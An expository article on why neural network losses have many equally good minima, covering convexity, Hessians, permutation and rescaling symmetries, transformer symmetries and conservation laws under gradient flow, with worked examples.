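# Why neural networks have many equally good minima, and why theory often assumes only one

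## Loss functions, minimisers and convexity

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the formula's errors small on a set of examples. There is almost never a single best choice, because many different weight settings fit the examples equally well, and these settings often form continuous curves or surfaces. Yet much of the mathematics that researchers apply to trained networks comes from older work in optimisation and statistics, where people routinely assume that the error function has a single lowest point.

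### Networks and how they train

The most basic kind of network passes its input through a series of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the sum. The bias counts as one more weight. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and their units are hidden units. A very common activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns a number z into max(z, 0), so positive numbers stay the same and negative ones become zero. Another is tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped curve that maps every number to between -1 and 1.

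Jentzen, Kuckuck and von Wurstemberger (2023), in *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning*, work through a network with one input x, two hidden ReLU units and one output. The first hidden unit computes max(x + 2, 0) and the second max(-x - 2, 0). The output is three times the first minus three times the second. For the input 2, the hidden units give 4 and 0, and the output is 12. This network has seven parameters, including an output bias of zero. A network with three inputs, hidden layers of six and three units, and one output has 49.

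Training needs a measure of error. Suppose there are M training examples, each an input x_m with a desired output y_m, and write f(x; w) for the network's output on x when its weights are w. The squared-error training loss is the average

L(w) = (1/M) × the sum over m of (f(x_m; w) - y_m)^2.

The examples stay fixed, so L is a function of the weights alone. The loss landscape is this function pictured as terrain, with one horizontal direction for each weight and the loss as the height.

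Gradient descent is the usual way downhill. The gradient of L is the list of its partial derivatives, one per weight, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Each step of gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient from the weights:

new w = w - η × (gradient of L at w).

The initial w is normally chosen at random. If all the hidden units in a layer started out identical, they would receive identical updates and stay identical, and the layer would be no better than a single unit. Random initialisation prevents this, but it also means that two runs on the same data start in different places and generally finish in different places.

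### Minimisers and the three kinds of convexity

A global minimiser of L is a weight setting w* with L(w*) ≤ L(w) for every w. A local minimiser need only satisfy this for w within some distance of it. Because the inequality allows ties, every point on a flat valley floor is a local minimiser. A strict local minimiser has lower loss than every other point near it, which rules out such ties. The gradient of a smooth function is zero at every local minimiser. Points where the gradient is zero are called critical points, and not all of them are local minimisers.

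Convexity is a condition on the shape of the whole landscape. Take two different weight settings v and w and a number t strictly between 0 and 1. The point tv + (1 - t)w lies on the straight line between them, and tL(v) + (1 - t)L(w) is the height at that point of a taut string running from one loss value to the other. The function is

- convex if L(tv + (1 - t)w) ≤ tL(v) + (1 - t)L(w), always;
- strictly convex if the same holds with < in place of ≤;
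- strongly convex if, for some fixed μ > 0, the loss lies below the string by at least (μ/2) t(1 - t) ||v - w||^2, where ||v - w|| is the distance between the two points.

In one variable, -x is convex but not strictly convex, because its graph is a straight line. The functions x^4 and e^x are strictly convex but not strongly convex, because x^4 is too flat near zero and e^x levels out as x decreases. The function x^2 is strongly convex, with μ = 2. Farina (2025) states in *The special case of convex functions*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that strong convexity implies strict convexity, which implies convexity, and that neither converse holds.

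Strict convexity matters here because a strictly convex function has at most one minimiser. The proof takes two lines.

Suppose a strictly convex loss L had two different minimisers v and w, both with the lowest loss m. Then L((v + w)/2) < L(v)/2 + L(w)/2 = m, so their midpoint would have a loss below the lowest, which is impossible.

Proofs that refer to "the" minimiser, for instance as the point that an algorithm converges to, usually rely on this lemma for uniqueness.

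A strictly convex function can have no minimiser. For example, e^x falls towards 0 as x goes to minus infinity but never reaches it, a standard warning that also appears in the course page *Convexity and uniqueness of solutions*. Jentzen and colleagues prove that a continuous, strongly convex function has exactly one minimiser, because it grows at least as fast as a parabola far from the origin and so cannot keep decreasing towards a limit at infinity. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes a similar problem in neural networks, where long, nearly flat channels in the loss landscapes of fully connected layers lead to local minima at infinity.

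If a function is convex but not strictly convex, the strict inequality in the two-line proof becomes ≤. The midpoint of two minimisers is then also a minimiser, as is every other point on the line segment between them. The minimisers therefore form a convex set, such as a point, a line segment or a flat sheet. Any local minimum of a convex function is also global.

### Curvature: the Hessian

The Hessian of L is the matrix of its second derivatives, with one row and one column per weight. For a single weight it is the ordinary second derivative. For many weights it records the curvature of the loss in every direction, and its eigenvalues summarise that record. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix merely stretches, the eigenvalue is the stretching factor, and for a Hessian this factor equals the curvature along that direction. (ReLU has a kink at zero, so a ReLU network's loss may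 lack these derivatives at some points.)

At a critical point, the loss curves upwards along the direction of each positive eigenvalue of the Hessian and downwards along the direction of each negative one. The point is a strict local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, a strict local maximum if all are negative, and a saddle point if both signs occur. A zero eigenvalue means only that the loss is flat to second order along its direction, which leaves open whether the loss rises or falls. For example, x^4, -x^4 and x^3 all have second derivative zero at x = 0, but the point is a minimum of the first, a maximum of the second and neither for the third. Lecture notes from Queen's University list a Hessian with zero eigenvalues, and no mix of positive and negative ones, among the uncertain cases. A Hessian with at least one zero eigenvalue is called singular and has no inverse.

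A twice-differentiable function is convex exactly when its Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at any point. It is strongly convex exactly when, for some μ > 0, every eigenvalue is at least μ at every point. Strict convexity has no equally simple test. Positive eigenvalues everywhere are sufficient but not necessary, since x^4 is strictly convex even though its second derivative is zero at x = 0.

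### A network with two weights

The smallest network with more than one minimiser has one input, one hidden unit without an activation function, and one output:

f(x) = abx,

where a is the weight into the hidden unit and b the weight out of it. Give it a single training example, input 1 with desired output 1, and its squared-error loss is (ab - 1)^2. Theorists like this example. Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, open their analysis with it, and *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) uses it to study gradient descent with finite steps. Both put a factor of one half in front, which changes none of the minimisers.

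The loss is zero exactly when ab = 1. These minimisers form a hyperbola with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by it leaves ab unchanged, so each minimiser gives many others. The points (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) are both minimisers, but their midpoint, (1.5, 0.75), has ab = 1.125 and a loss of about 0.016. A convex function cannot rise between two of its minimisers, so this loss is not convex. The rise is larger between (1, 1) and (-1, -1), whose midpoint, the origin, has a loss of 1.

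The gradient has entries 2(ab - 1)b and 2(ab - 1)a, which are both zero only on the curve ab = 1 or at the origin. *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (2022) gives a formula for the Hessian of any loss that depends on two weights through their product. For this loss, the Hessian has rows (2b^2, 4ab - 2) and (4ab - 2, 2a^2). At the origin the rows are (0, -2) and (-2, 0), with eigenvalues 2 and -2. The origin is therefore a saddle, because the loss falls along a = b and rises along a = -b. At (1, 1) both rows are (2, 2), and the eigenvalues are 4 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction (1, -1), which is tangent to the curve of minimisers at that point. So (1, 1) is a global minimiser but not a strict local minimum, because nearby points on the curve have the same loss.

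The starting point determines which minimiser training finds. Gradient descent from (0.5, 1) with η = 0.1 first moves to (0.6, 1.05), which lowers the loss from 0.25 to about 0.14. Lejay and colleagues show that a^2 - b^2 stays constant in the limit of very small steps, so this path ends near (0.83, 1.20). The path from (1, 0.5) ends near (1.20, 0.83), and the path from (-0.5, -1) ends on the other branch. All three runs reach loss zero. A run that starts exactly on the line b = -a converges to the saddle, but a random start has probability zero of landing on that line.

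### Three claims that people run together

People often say "neural network losses are not convex" as shorthand for two other claims, that these losses have several minimisers and that they have bad local minima, meaning local minima with a higher loss than the global minimum. A few simple functions show that these are different properties.

| Loss | Convex? | Global minimisers | Bad local minima |
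|---|---|---|---|
| x^2 | yes, strongly | one | none |
| (a + b - 1)^2 | yes, but not strictly | a straight line | none |
| x^2 / (1 + x^2) | no | one | none |
| (ab - 1)^2 | no | a curve in two branches | none |
| (x^2 - 1)^2 + 0.3x | no | one, near x = -1.04 | one, near x = 0.96 |

The second row is ordinary linear regression with the same input entered twice. Only the sum of the two weights matters, so the loss has many minimisers even though it is convex. Having two minimisers does rule out strict convexity, and a bad local minimum rules out convexity altogether. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a loss whose minimisers form a curved surface cannot be convex either.

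The non-convexity of neural network losses comes from how the prediction depends on the weights, not from the error measure. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, note that the landscapes are highly non-convex even though the loss functions are convex. In the two-weight example, (z - 1)^2 is strictly convex in the prediction z and has the single minimiser z = 1. The loss becomes non-convex only when the product ab replaces z. There is still one best function, but infinitely many pairs of weights represent it, namely all those with ab = 1.

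Whether a network has bad local minima depends much more on the details. Linear networks, which have no activation functions, have none under the squared-error loss. Lejay and colleagues prove this for any depth, assuming only that no column of the input data is a linear combination of the others. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) proves that even a very slight nonlinearity produces bad local minima in most cases, and that ReLU-like networks with one hidden layer have infinitely many local minima for almost all practical datasets. However, *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies an exception, in which two ReLU units learn to match two target units. If the angle between the target units is below a threshold, every local minimum with nonzero weight vectors is global. The loss is still not convex,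 and it has more than one minimiser because swapping the two units leaves the loss unchanged.

Proofs that bad minima exist do not show whether training reaches them. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) trained simulated "student" networks of ReLU units to imitate a "teacher" network of the same kind, measuring the error over the whole distribution of random inputs. When student and teacher had the same number of units, many of the 10,000 random starts got stuck, and the final losses clustered at a few discrete levels. Each level corresponds to a certain number of student units pointing away from the teacher's, with the remaining units compensating for them. With a 17-unit teacher, giving the student two extra units nearly removed the problem, and the final losses clustered close to zero. The setting is idealised, but the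 result fits the common observation that large networks usually train to a good solution.

Widening a network makes a good minimum easier to reach but not unique, because the spare units also create more good minima. A network with more weights than it needs to fit its data is overparameterised, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes how this produces large sets of weight settings with the same outputs.

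Much theory about trained models assumes a strictly convex loss, and so a single minimiser, although real networks have many. The questions are where these minimisers come from, and which results fail, still hold or can be repaired without the assumption of a single one.

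## Swapping hidden units: many copies of every solution

The simplest source of extra minimisers is that the units of a hidden layer have no natural order. The next layer sums their contributions, and the order of the terms does not affect the sum. If two units swap places, each keeping its incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. But the list of weights is different, so the loss has the same value at two points. A change of weights that leaves the output the same for every input is called a weight-space symmetry, and this one is called permutation symmetry.

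### Reordering a layer

Take a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = W2 σ(W1 x + b1) + b2.

Each row of the matrix W1 holds one hidden unit's incoming weights, and b1 holds the units' biases. Each column of W2 holds one hidden unit's outgoing weights. The activation function σ acts on each entry of its input separately. A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in every row and every column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a column vector by P reorders its entries, and multiplying the result by the transpose Pᵀ restores the original order, so PᵀP is the identity matrix.

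To reorder the units, replace W1 by PW1, b1 by Pb1 and W2 by W2Pᵀ. The hidden layer now contributes

W2 Pᵀ σ(PW1 x + Pb1) = W2 PᵀP σ(W1 x + b1) = W2 σ(W1 x + b1),

which is what it contributed before. The first step works because σ treats every entry alike, so it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it. In a deeper network the same argument applies to each hidden layer in turn. It does not apply to the input and output layers, whose entries have fixed meanings. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, give this derivation and credit the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who noted the symmetry in 1990.

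Transformers, the architecture of most current language models, also have parts that can be swapped. Their attention layers consist of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weight matrices, and an output matrix combines the results. Zhao and colleagues point out that the heads can be reordered without changing the layer's output, as long as the matching blocks of the output matrix are reordered with them. A layer with 12 heads has 479,001,600 possible orders.

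Networks with tanh units have a second symmetry. Because tanh(-z) = -tanh(z), reversing the signs of a unit's bias and incoming weights reverses the sign of its output, and reversing the signs of its outgoing weights as well cancels the change. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, note that the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(-z)), has nearly the same symmetry. Flipping a sigmoid unit adds a constant to the next layer's inputs, which that layer's biases can absorb. ReLU has no sign-flip symmetry, since a ReLU unit and its flipped version respond to opposite halves of the number line. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) includes the result that reorderings and sign flips are the only symmetries of tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant units.

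### Counting the copies

A layer of h units has h! = h × (h - 1) × ... × 1 possible orders, and each order gives a weight setting that computes the same function. In a tanh layer, flipping the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged, which multiplies the count by 2^h.

| Units in the layer | Reorderings (h!) | With tanh sign flips (2^h × h!) |
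|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 48 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 3,715,891,200 |
| 512 | about 3 × 10^1166 | about 5 × 10^1320 |

With several hidden layers, the total number of reorderings is the product of the numbers for each layer. For a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, Ainsworth and colleagues report 10^3498 reorderings, but calculating (512!)^3 directly gives about 4 × 10^3499. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, they report 10^55109, compared with roughly 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

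The full count requires that no two units in a layer have the same weights. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019) state this condition in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*. If two units are identical, swapping them leaves the weights unchanged, so the number of distinct copies halves.

Reorderings and sign flips only move weights around or change their signs, so they preserve the sum of the squared weights. All the copies of a solution therefore lie on one sphere around the origin, as Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) observed in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*. Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights that practitioners often add to the loss, is the same for every copy, so it cannot single one out.

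Neighbouring copies can be close together, since swapping two units out of a thousand changes about 0.2% of the layer's weights. Chen and Hecht-Nielsen (1991), in *On the geometry of feedforward neural network weight spaces*, proved that the average distance between copies on a sphere of finite size goes to zero as the number of weights grows. This result can only apply to neighbouring copies, because two copies picked at random are far apart. In a tanh network with one hidden layer and no output bias, the average of the copies is the origin, so the root-mean-square distance between two random copies is √2 times the radius of the sphere.

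### Averaging the copies

The absolute value of a number is a sum of two ReLU units:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x).

A network with two hidden ReLU units and no biases can represent |x| exactly, with input weights (1, -1) and output weights (1, 1). Swapping the units gives a second exact solution, with input weights (-1, 1) and the same output weights. The average of the two solutions has input weights (0, 0), so it outputs 0 for every x.

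Suppose the training examples are the inputs -1 and 1, both with desired output 1. The two solutions have loss 0. At a fraction t of the way along the straight line between them, the network computes |1 - 2t| × |x|, and its loss is (1 - |1 - 2t|)^2. The loss rises to 0.25 a quarter of the way along and to 1 at the midpoint, so it is not convex.

The argument works for much larger networks. Grosse and Ba teach it in *CSC421/2516 Lectures 7–8* as the standard reason why training a network with hidden units is not a convex problem. Take a minimiser and average all h! reorderings of one of its layers. If the loss were convex, the average would be a minimiser too, because the minimisers of a convex function form a convex set. Each unit occupies each position in (h - 1)! of the reorderings, so every position in the average holds the same weights, the mean over all the units. A layer of h identical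 units is equivalent to a single unit with outgoing weights h times as large. So if a layer of identical units cannot reach the minimum loss, the loss is not convex.

This argument proves nothing if a single unit can fit the data. The two-weight example f(x) = abx has only one hidden unit, so there is nothing to reorder. But that unit has no activation function, which makes it an odd function, like tanh, so changing (a, b) to (-a, -b) leaves f unchanged. This sign flip maps each branch of the curve ab = 1 onto the other. Averaging any minimiser with its mirror image gives the origin, which is the saddle and not a minimiser.

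For tanh networks, sign flips give a stronger conclusion than reordering does. Averaging a network's weights with those of a copy in which every unit in one layer is flipped makes all the weights into and out of that layer zero. The averaged network's output doesn't depend on its input, so the loss could be convex only if some constant output fitted the training data as well as anything the network can compute.

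### Which copy training reaches

Reordering the weights does not change the loss, so it reorders the gradient in the same way. Write πw for the weights w after a reordering π. One step of gradient descent from πw then gives

πw - η × (gradient at πw) = π(w - η × (gradient at w)),

which is the reordered version of the step from w. By repetition, a run that starts from reordered weights is the original run with its units in a different order from beginning to end. The usual random initialisation draws the weights within a layer independently from one distribution, so every ordering of the starting weights is equally likely. The run therefore has the same chance of ending at any one copy of a solution as at any other. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) includes this as a formal proposition, and Ainsworth and colleagues conclude that only the random seed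 decides which copy a run reaches. (They also give algorithms that undo the reordering afterwards, so that two networks can be averaged.)

Sign flips work the same way when the initial distribution is symmetric around zero. In the two-weight example, the runs from (0.5, 1) and (-0.5, -1) are mirror images at every step, and over many random starts about half the runs end on each branch.

The equal odds hold only among copies of the same solution. Runs can also end elsewhere, with different odds. For example, the |x| network can be trained in small steps, with both output weights starting at 1 and the input weights w1 and w2 drawn at random between -0.4 and 0.4. With probability 1/4, w1 is positive and w2 is negative. Each unit then responds to a different one of the two training inputs and behaves like a separate two-weight example whose product grows to 1, so the network learns |x|. With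 probability 1/4 the signs are reversed, and training finds the swapped solution. With probability 1/2 both input weights have the same sign, so one of the training inputs activates neither unit. The output for that input stays at 0, and the loss settles at 0.5.

The symmetry of the gradient also keeps identical units identical, because swapping them changes nothing and so their gradients must be equal. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, prove this for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They also prove that if no two units are identical at the start, no two become identical in any finite time. Two units can still get arbitrarily close, and some runs converge to a point where they coincide.

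### Saddle points between the copies

To get from one solution of the |x| network to the other by any continuous path, the first input weight has to go from positive to negative. At the moment it passes through zero, only the second unit can respond to anything, and it responds to just one of the two training inputs. The loss there is at least 0.5. A path that climbs no higher than that does exist:

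1. Lower the first unit's output weight from 1 to 0. The loss rises to 0.5.
2. Change the first unit's input weight from 1 to -1. Nothing happens to the output, because this unit's output weight is zero.
3. Both units now have input weight -1. Move the output weight from the second unit to the first, keeping the sum at 1. The loss stays at 0.5.
4. Change the second unit's input weight from -1 to 1, then raise its output weight to 1. The loss falls back to 0.

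In the middle of this path the network is a one-unit network in disguise, with its single unit entered twice.

Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, studied these duplicated networks in general. If a network with h - 1 hidden units and one output is at a critical point, we can duplicate a hidden unit with outgoing weight v and give the two copies outgoing weights λv and (1 - λ)v. The larger network computes the same function for every λ. Its gradient is also zero, because each derivative for a copy is a multiple of the corresponding derivative for the original unit. Each critical point of the smaller network therefore gives a line of critical points in the larger one.

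Whether these points are saddles depends on how the loss changes when the incoming weights of the two duplicates move apart. Fukumizu and Amari show that in those directions the Hessian is λ(1 - λ)v^2 times a fixed matrix A, which depends on the data and the smaller network. If A has both positive and negative eigenvalues, every point on the line is a saddle. If all of A's eigenvalues are positive and the smaller network was at a minimum whose Hessian has only positive eigenvalues, the points with λ between 0 and 1 are local minima and the others are saddles. If all of A's eigenvalues are negative, it is the other way round.

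In one of Fukumizu and Amari's simulations, a network with three hidden units started training close to a segment of such local minima. Its weights were updated after each example, so they moved randomly as well as downhill. The error barely changed for about 50,000 passes through the data and then dropped sharply. They explain the plateau by the time the weights take to drift randomly along the segment to the part where the points are saddles and the loss can fall.

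Brea and colleagues used this to construct paths between copies. They take a trained network and gradually bring the incoming weight vectors of two units in a layer together, retraining all the other weights at each step. When the two vectors coincide, they make the units' outgoing weights equal. At this "permutation point" the units can exchange labels without any jump in the weights, and the path then descends to the swapped copy. Permutation points are critical points whose Hessian has at most one negative eigenvalue and at least as many zero eigenvalues as the next layer has units. Paths of constant loss connect each permutation point to every other ordering of the layer.

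For each way of merging two units to get a given smaller network, a layer of n units has (n - 1)/2 times as many permutation points as the larger network has copies of its minimum, or about 256 times as many for a layer of 512 units. Brea and colleagues tested their paths on networks with two hidden layers of 10 to 25 units, trained to reproduce the outputs of a handwritten-digit classifier. In most cases the loss rose steadily up to the permutation point, so the point was a saddle. The rise was smaller in wider networks, and accuracy on the training images fell only slightly.

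A single spare unit can remove the climb. Şimşek and colleagues consider a network with just enough units to fit its data perfectly, whose solution is unique up to reordering. The copies of this solution are isolated points. (They leave out ReLU and linear units, whose copies are never isolated because the weights can also be rescaled.) Adding one unit to each hidden layer joins all the copies into one connected set with zero loss. The spare unit has outgoing weights of zero, so its incoming weights can change freely until they match those of another unit. The outgoing weights can then pass from that unit to the spare one, with their sum fixed, which makes the other unit the new spare. Repeating these moves can put the units in any order. In the |x| network, a third unit would likewise remove the climb to 0.5.

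Spare units also change the balance between minima and saddles. Şimşek and colleagues count the flat pieces that make up the set of minima and the flat pieces of critical points that come from smaller, worse-fitting networks. The pieces from smaller networks outnumber the pieces of minima when there are few spare units, but adding enough units reverses this. According to *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026), the crossover comes at about 1.5 times the minimum width. These counts don't measure how likely training is to run into either kind of piece.

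*Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* gives more direct evidence on that point, from networks of one to five hidden units on a task with two inputs. Without biases, between 10% and 30% of random starts ended on a segment of local minima with duplicated units. With biases, almost all of these segments disappeared. The |x| network has no biases, so the half of its runs that got stuck are an extreme case of a problem that more realistic networks seldom have.

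### Searching only one copy

If every solution has h! copies, a search could in principle cover only one ordering of the hidden units. One way is to require the hidden units' biases to be in decreasing order, b_1 ≥ b_2 ≥ ... ≥ b_h. Every weight setting can be reordered to satisfy this, in only one way unless some biases are equal, so the allowed region takes up 1/h! of the weight space. In a tanh network, also requiring all the biases to be nonnegative reduces the share to 1/(2^h × h!).

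Hecht-Nielsen found the first region of this kind in 1990, a cone that contains a copy of every weight setting. According to Zhao and colleagues, the cone takes up 1/h of the weight space for a network with one hidden layer, so it still contains many duplicates. Chen and colleagues later derived minimal regions for tanh networks, shaped like a wedge and a cone, that take up only a tiny fraction of the space.

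The saving is much less useful than it sounds. Reed and Marks mention a test with simulated annealing, a search method that tries random changes, where the restriction roughly halved the search time on a toy problem. The restriction doesn't help gradient descent, because it follows a single path downhill and the regions are all alike. A hard boundary could even create poor local minima along its edge.

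Gradient descent can leave the region it starts in, although Reed and Marks say the symmetry keeps it there. The result of Şimşek and colleagues only rules out two units becoming equal in all their weights at once, so the order of the units by a single weight can still change. For example, if the |x| network starts with input weights 0.2 and 0.1 and output weights 0.1 and 1, one step with η = 0.2 moves the input weights to about 0.22 and 0.28, which reverses their order. The run is then in another region, but this does no harm because that region contains a copy of everything in the first.

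Fixing the order of the hidden units leaves more than one minimiser. In the |x| network, requiring w1 ≥ w2 rules out the swapped solution, but the first unit can still have any positive input weight, as long as its output weight is the reciprocal.

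## Rescaling weights: continuous valleys of equal loss

In the |x| network, each hidden unit can be rescaled to have an input weight of any size, as long as its output weight is the reciprocal of that size. For each ordering of the units, the exact solutions therefore form a two-dimensional surface, with one dimension per unit. Each surface is a valley, a connected set of weight settings with the same minimal loss, and reordering the units moves a solution to a separate valley.

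### Rescaling one unit

Multiplying a number by a positive c does not change its sign, so ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z). Take a hidden unit with incoming weights u, bias β and outgoing weights v. Then

(v/c) × ReLU(cu·x + cβ) = v × ReLU(u·x + β)

for every input x, and the next layer receives the same numbers as before. Every hidden unit has its own factor c, so a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 512 units has 1,536 independent ways to slide through weight space without changing its output. The factor must be positive, because ReLU has no sign-flip symmetry.

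Unlike reordered copies of a network, which train identically apart from the order of their units, rescaled copies train differently because two points with the same loss can have different gradients, as Zhao and colleagues point out. In the two-weight example, (1, 0.5) and (2, 0.25) both have ab = 0.5 and a loss of 0.25, but their gradients have lengths of about 1.12 and 2.02. There is therefore no reason to expect training runs from random starts to end up spread evenly along a valley.

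### Larger families of symmetries

Without an activation function between two layers, the weights can vary much more freely without changing the network's output. If h units connect the weight matrices W1 and W2, we can replace W1 with GW1 and W2 with W2G⁻¹ for any invertible h × h matrix G, since W2G⁻¹GW1 = W2W1. This gives h² free dimensions. The two-weight example is the case h = 1, where G is a nonzero number.

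Batch normalisation, a common step before the activation function, subtracts the mean of a unit's values over the current batch of examples and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by a positive c multiplies both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation by c, so c cancels and the outgoing weights need no adjustment.

Classifiers usually end with a softmax, which turns scores z_1, z_2, ... into probabilities proportional to e^(z_1), e^(z_2), .... Adding the same number to every score multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. If the scores are Wx plus biases, we can therefore add the same vector to every row of W and the same number to every bias without changing the classifier's output.

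Transformers combine several of these symmetries. Each attention head multiplies a token's vector x, written as a row, by a matrix Q to get a query and by a matrix K to get a key, each with d_h numbers. The attention score between tokens x and y is xQKᵀyᵀ, so replacing Q by QM and K by K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the score unchanged for any invertible matrix M. The head's value matrix V and output matrix O have the same freedom because they appear only as the product VOᵀ. The residual stream, the vector that all the layers read from and add to, can also be rotated if every matrix that writes to it applies the rotation and every matrix that reads from it undoes the rotation. The layers read the stream through a normalisation that divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotation does not change. This division also cancels any change in the stream's overall scale. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling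 Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write out the attention-head and rotation symmetries in order to merge separately trained models.

| Part of the network | Change that leaves the output the same | Free dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit | incoming weights and bias × c, outgoing weights ÷ c, with c > 0 | 1 per unit |
| Two linear layers joined by h units | W1 → GW1, W2 → W2G⁻¹ | h² |
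| Unit before batch normalisation | incoming weights × c, with c > 0 | 1 per unit |
| Softmax layer with n inputs | add one vector to every row of W and one number to every bias | n + 1 |
| Gated unit (SwiGLU) | value-branch weights × c, outgoing weights ÷ c | 1 per unit |
| Query and key matrices | Q → QM, K → K(M⁻¹)ᵀ | d_h² per head, or d_h with rotary encoding |
| Value and output matrices | V → VM, O → O(M⁻¹)ᵀ | d_h² per head |
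| Residual stream of d numbers | rotate and rescale the whole stream | d(d - 1)/2 + 1 |

(SwiGLU, a common hidden layer in language models, multiplies the output of a "gate" branch by that of a linear "value" branch.)

Rotary position encoding, which many current language models use to represent the order of tokens, restricts only the query-key symmetry. It inserts a rotation R between Q and Kᵀ that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so M cancels only if it commutes with R at every distance. R rotates the d_h coordinates in pairs, each at its own speed, so M can only rotate and scale each pair separately, which leaves two free parameters per pair. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, for typical weights, such a layer has no symmetries beyond these, the value-output symmetry and the reordering of heads. The older sinusoidal encoding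 adds a fixed vector to each token and leaves both symmetries intact.

In a layer with 12 heads of width 64, rotary encoding cuts the number of query-key symmetry dimensions from 49,152 to 768. Tran and colleagues suggest this helps explain the method's popularity, since less redundancy lets the same number of weights represent more functions. But the number of dimensions removed is only about 2% of the layer's 2.4 million attention weights, so this can hardly be the main reason.

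### Why a valley forces a zero eigenvalue

Suppose a continuous symmetry moves a minimum w* along a smooth curve w(t), with w(0) = w*. The symmetry preserves the loss at w* and at all the points around it, so every w(t) is also a minimum. Assuming that the loss is smooth there,

gradient of L at w(t) = 0 for every t.

Differentiating both sides with respect to t at t = 0 gives, by the chain rule,

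H w′(0) = 0,

where H is the Hessian at w* and w′(0) is the velocity of the curve. If the symmetry really moves w*, this velocity is not zero. It is then an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue zero, so the Hessian is singular.

In the two-weight example, rescaling moves (1, 1) along the curve (c, 1/c), whose velocity at c = 1 is (1, -1). As the proof requires, this velocity is an eigenvector of the Hessian at (1, 1) with eigenvalue 0. The other eigenvalue is 4, and its eigenvector (1, 1) points across the valley. At a general point (c, 1/c) the eigenvalues are 0 and 2(c² + 1/c²), so the valley's walls get steeper as c moves away from 1.

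A symmetry guarantees a zero eigenvalue only if it moves the point. Rescaling leaves the origin fixed, and the Hessian there has no zero eigenvalue. Similarly, rescaling gives no zero eigenvalue for a ReLU unit whose weights are all zero.

At a minimum, each independent direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss gives the Hessian another zero eigenvalue. A ReLU network has at least one such direction per hidden unit at a typical minimum. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives the corresponding equation for points that are not minima. For rescaling, the equation has an extra term containing the gradient, so the Hessian need not have a zero eigenvalue at those points. The softmax shift moves every weight setting by the same vector, so this term vanishes and the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at every weight setting.

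Zero eigenvalues can also arise without any of these symmetries. The Hessian of a trained network typically has a few large eigenvalues and a large cluster near zero. Rescaling gives only one zero per hidden unit, which explains little of that cluster when each unit has hundreds of weights. A shortage of data doesn't explain it either, since the cluster persists when there are many more examples than weights. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, traces it to symmetries of the Hessian itself at a nearby idealised network, obtained, for example, by removing a bias or making the data more regular. For one such network, trained on 15 classes, only 29 eigenvalues stay clearly above zero. Undoing the idealisation spreads the exact zeros into a cluster.

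### What gradient flow conserves

The loss is constant along the curve that a symmetry traces out, so the gradient is perpendicular to the symmetry's velocity everywhere, not only at minima. Gradient flow therefore never moves in the direction of the symmetry. In the two-weight example, the velocity of rescaling at (a, b) is (a, -b), which is half the gradient of a² - b². Under gradient flow,

d(a² - b²)/dt = 2a × (-2(ab - 1)b) - 2b × (-2(ab - 1)a) = 0.

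So a² - b² keeps its starting value, which determines the end point. Starting from (2, 0), that value is 4. At the end ab = 1, so a² - 1/a² = 4, which gives a² = 2 + √5 and an end point of about (2.06, 0.49). *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) derives the same conserved quantity for f(x) = abx and shows that it holds for any dataset.

Kunin and colleagues extend the argument to deep networks, by analogy with Noether's theorem in physics, which links symmetries to conserved quantities such as energy. They find three conserved quantities:

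- for a ReLU unit, the sum of squares of its incoming weights and bias, minus that of its outgoing weights;
- for a unit before batch normalisation, the sum of squares of its incoming weights;
- for a softmax layer, the sum of each column of weights.

If a ReLU unit's incoming weights have sum of squares p and its outgoing weights have sum of squares q, rescaling by c changes the conserved quantity from p - q to c²p - q/c². This always increases with c, so in a network with one hidden layer, exactly one point on a rescaling valley has the same conserved quantities as the starting weights.

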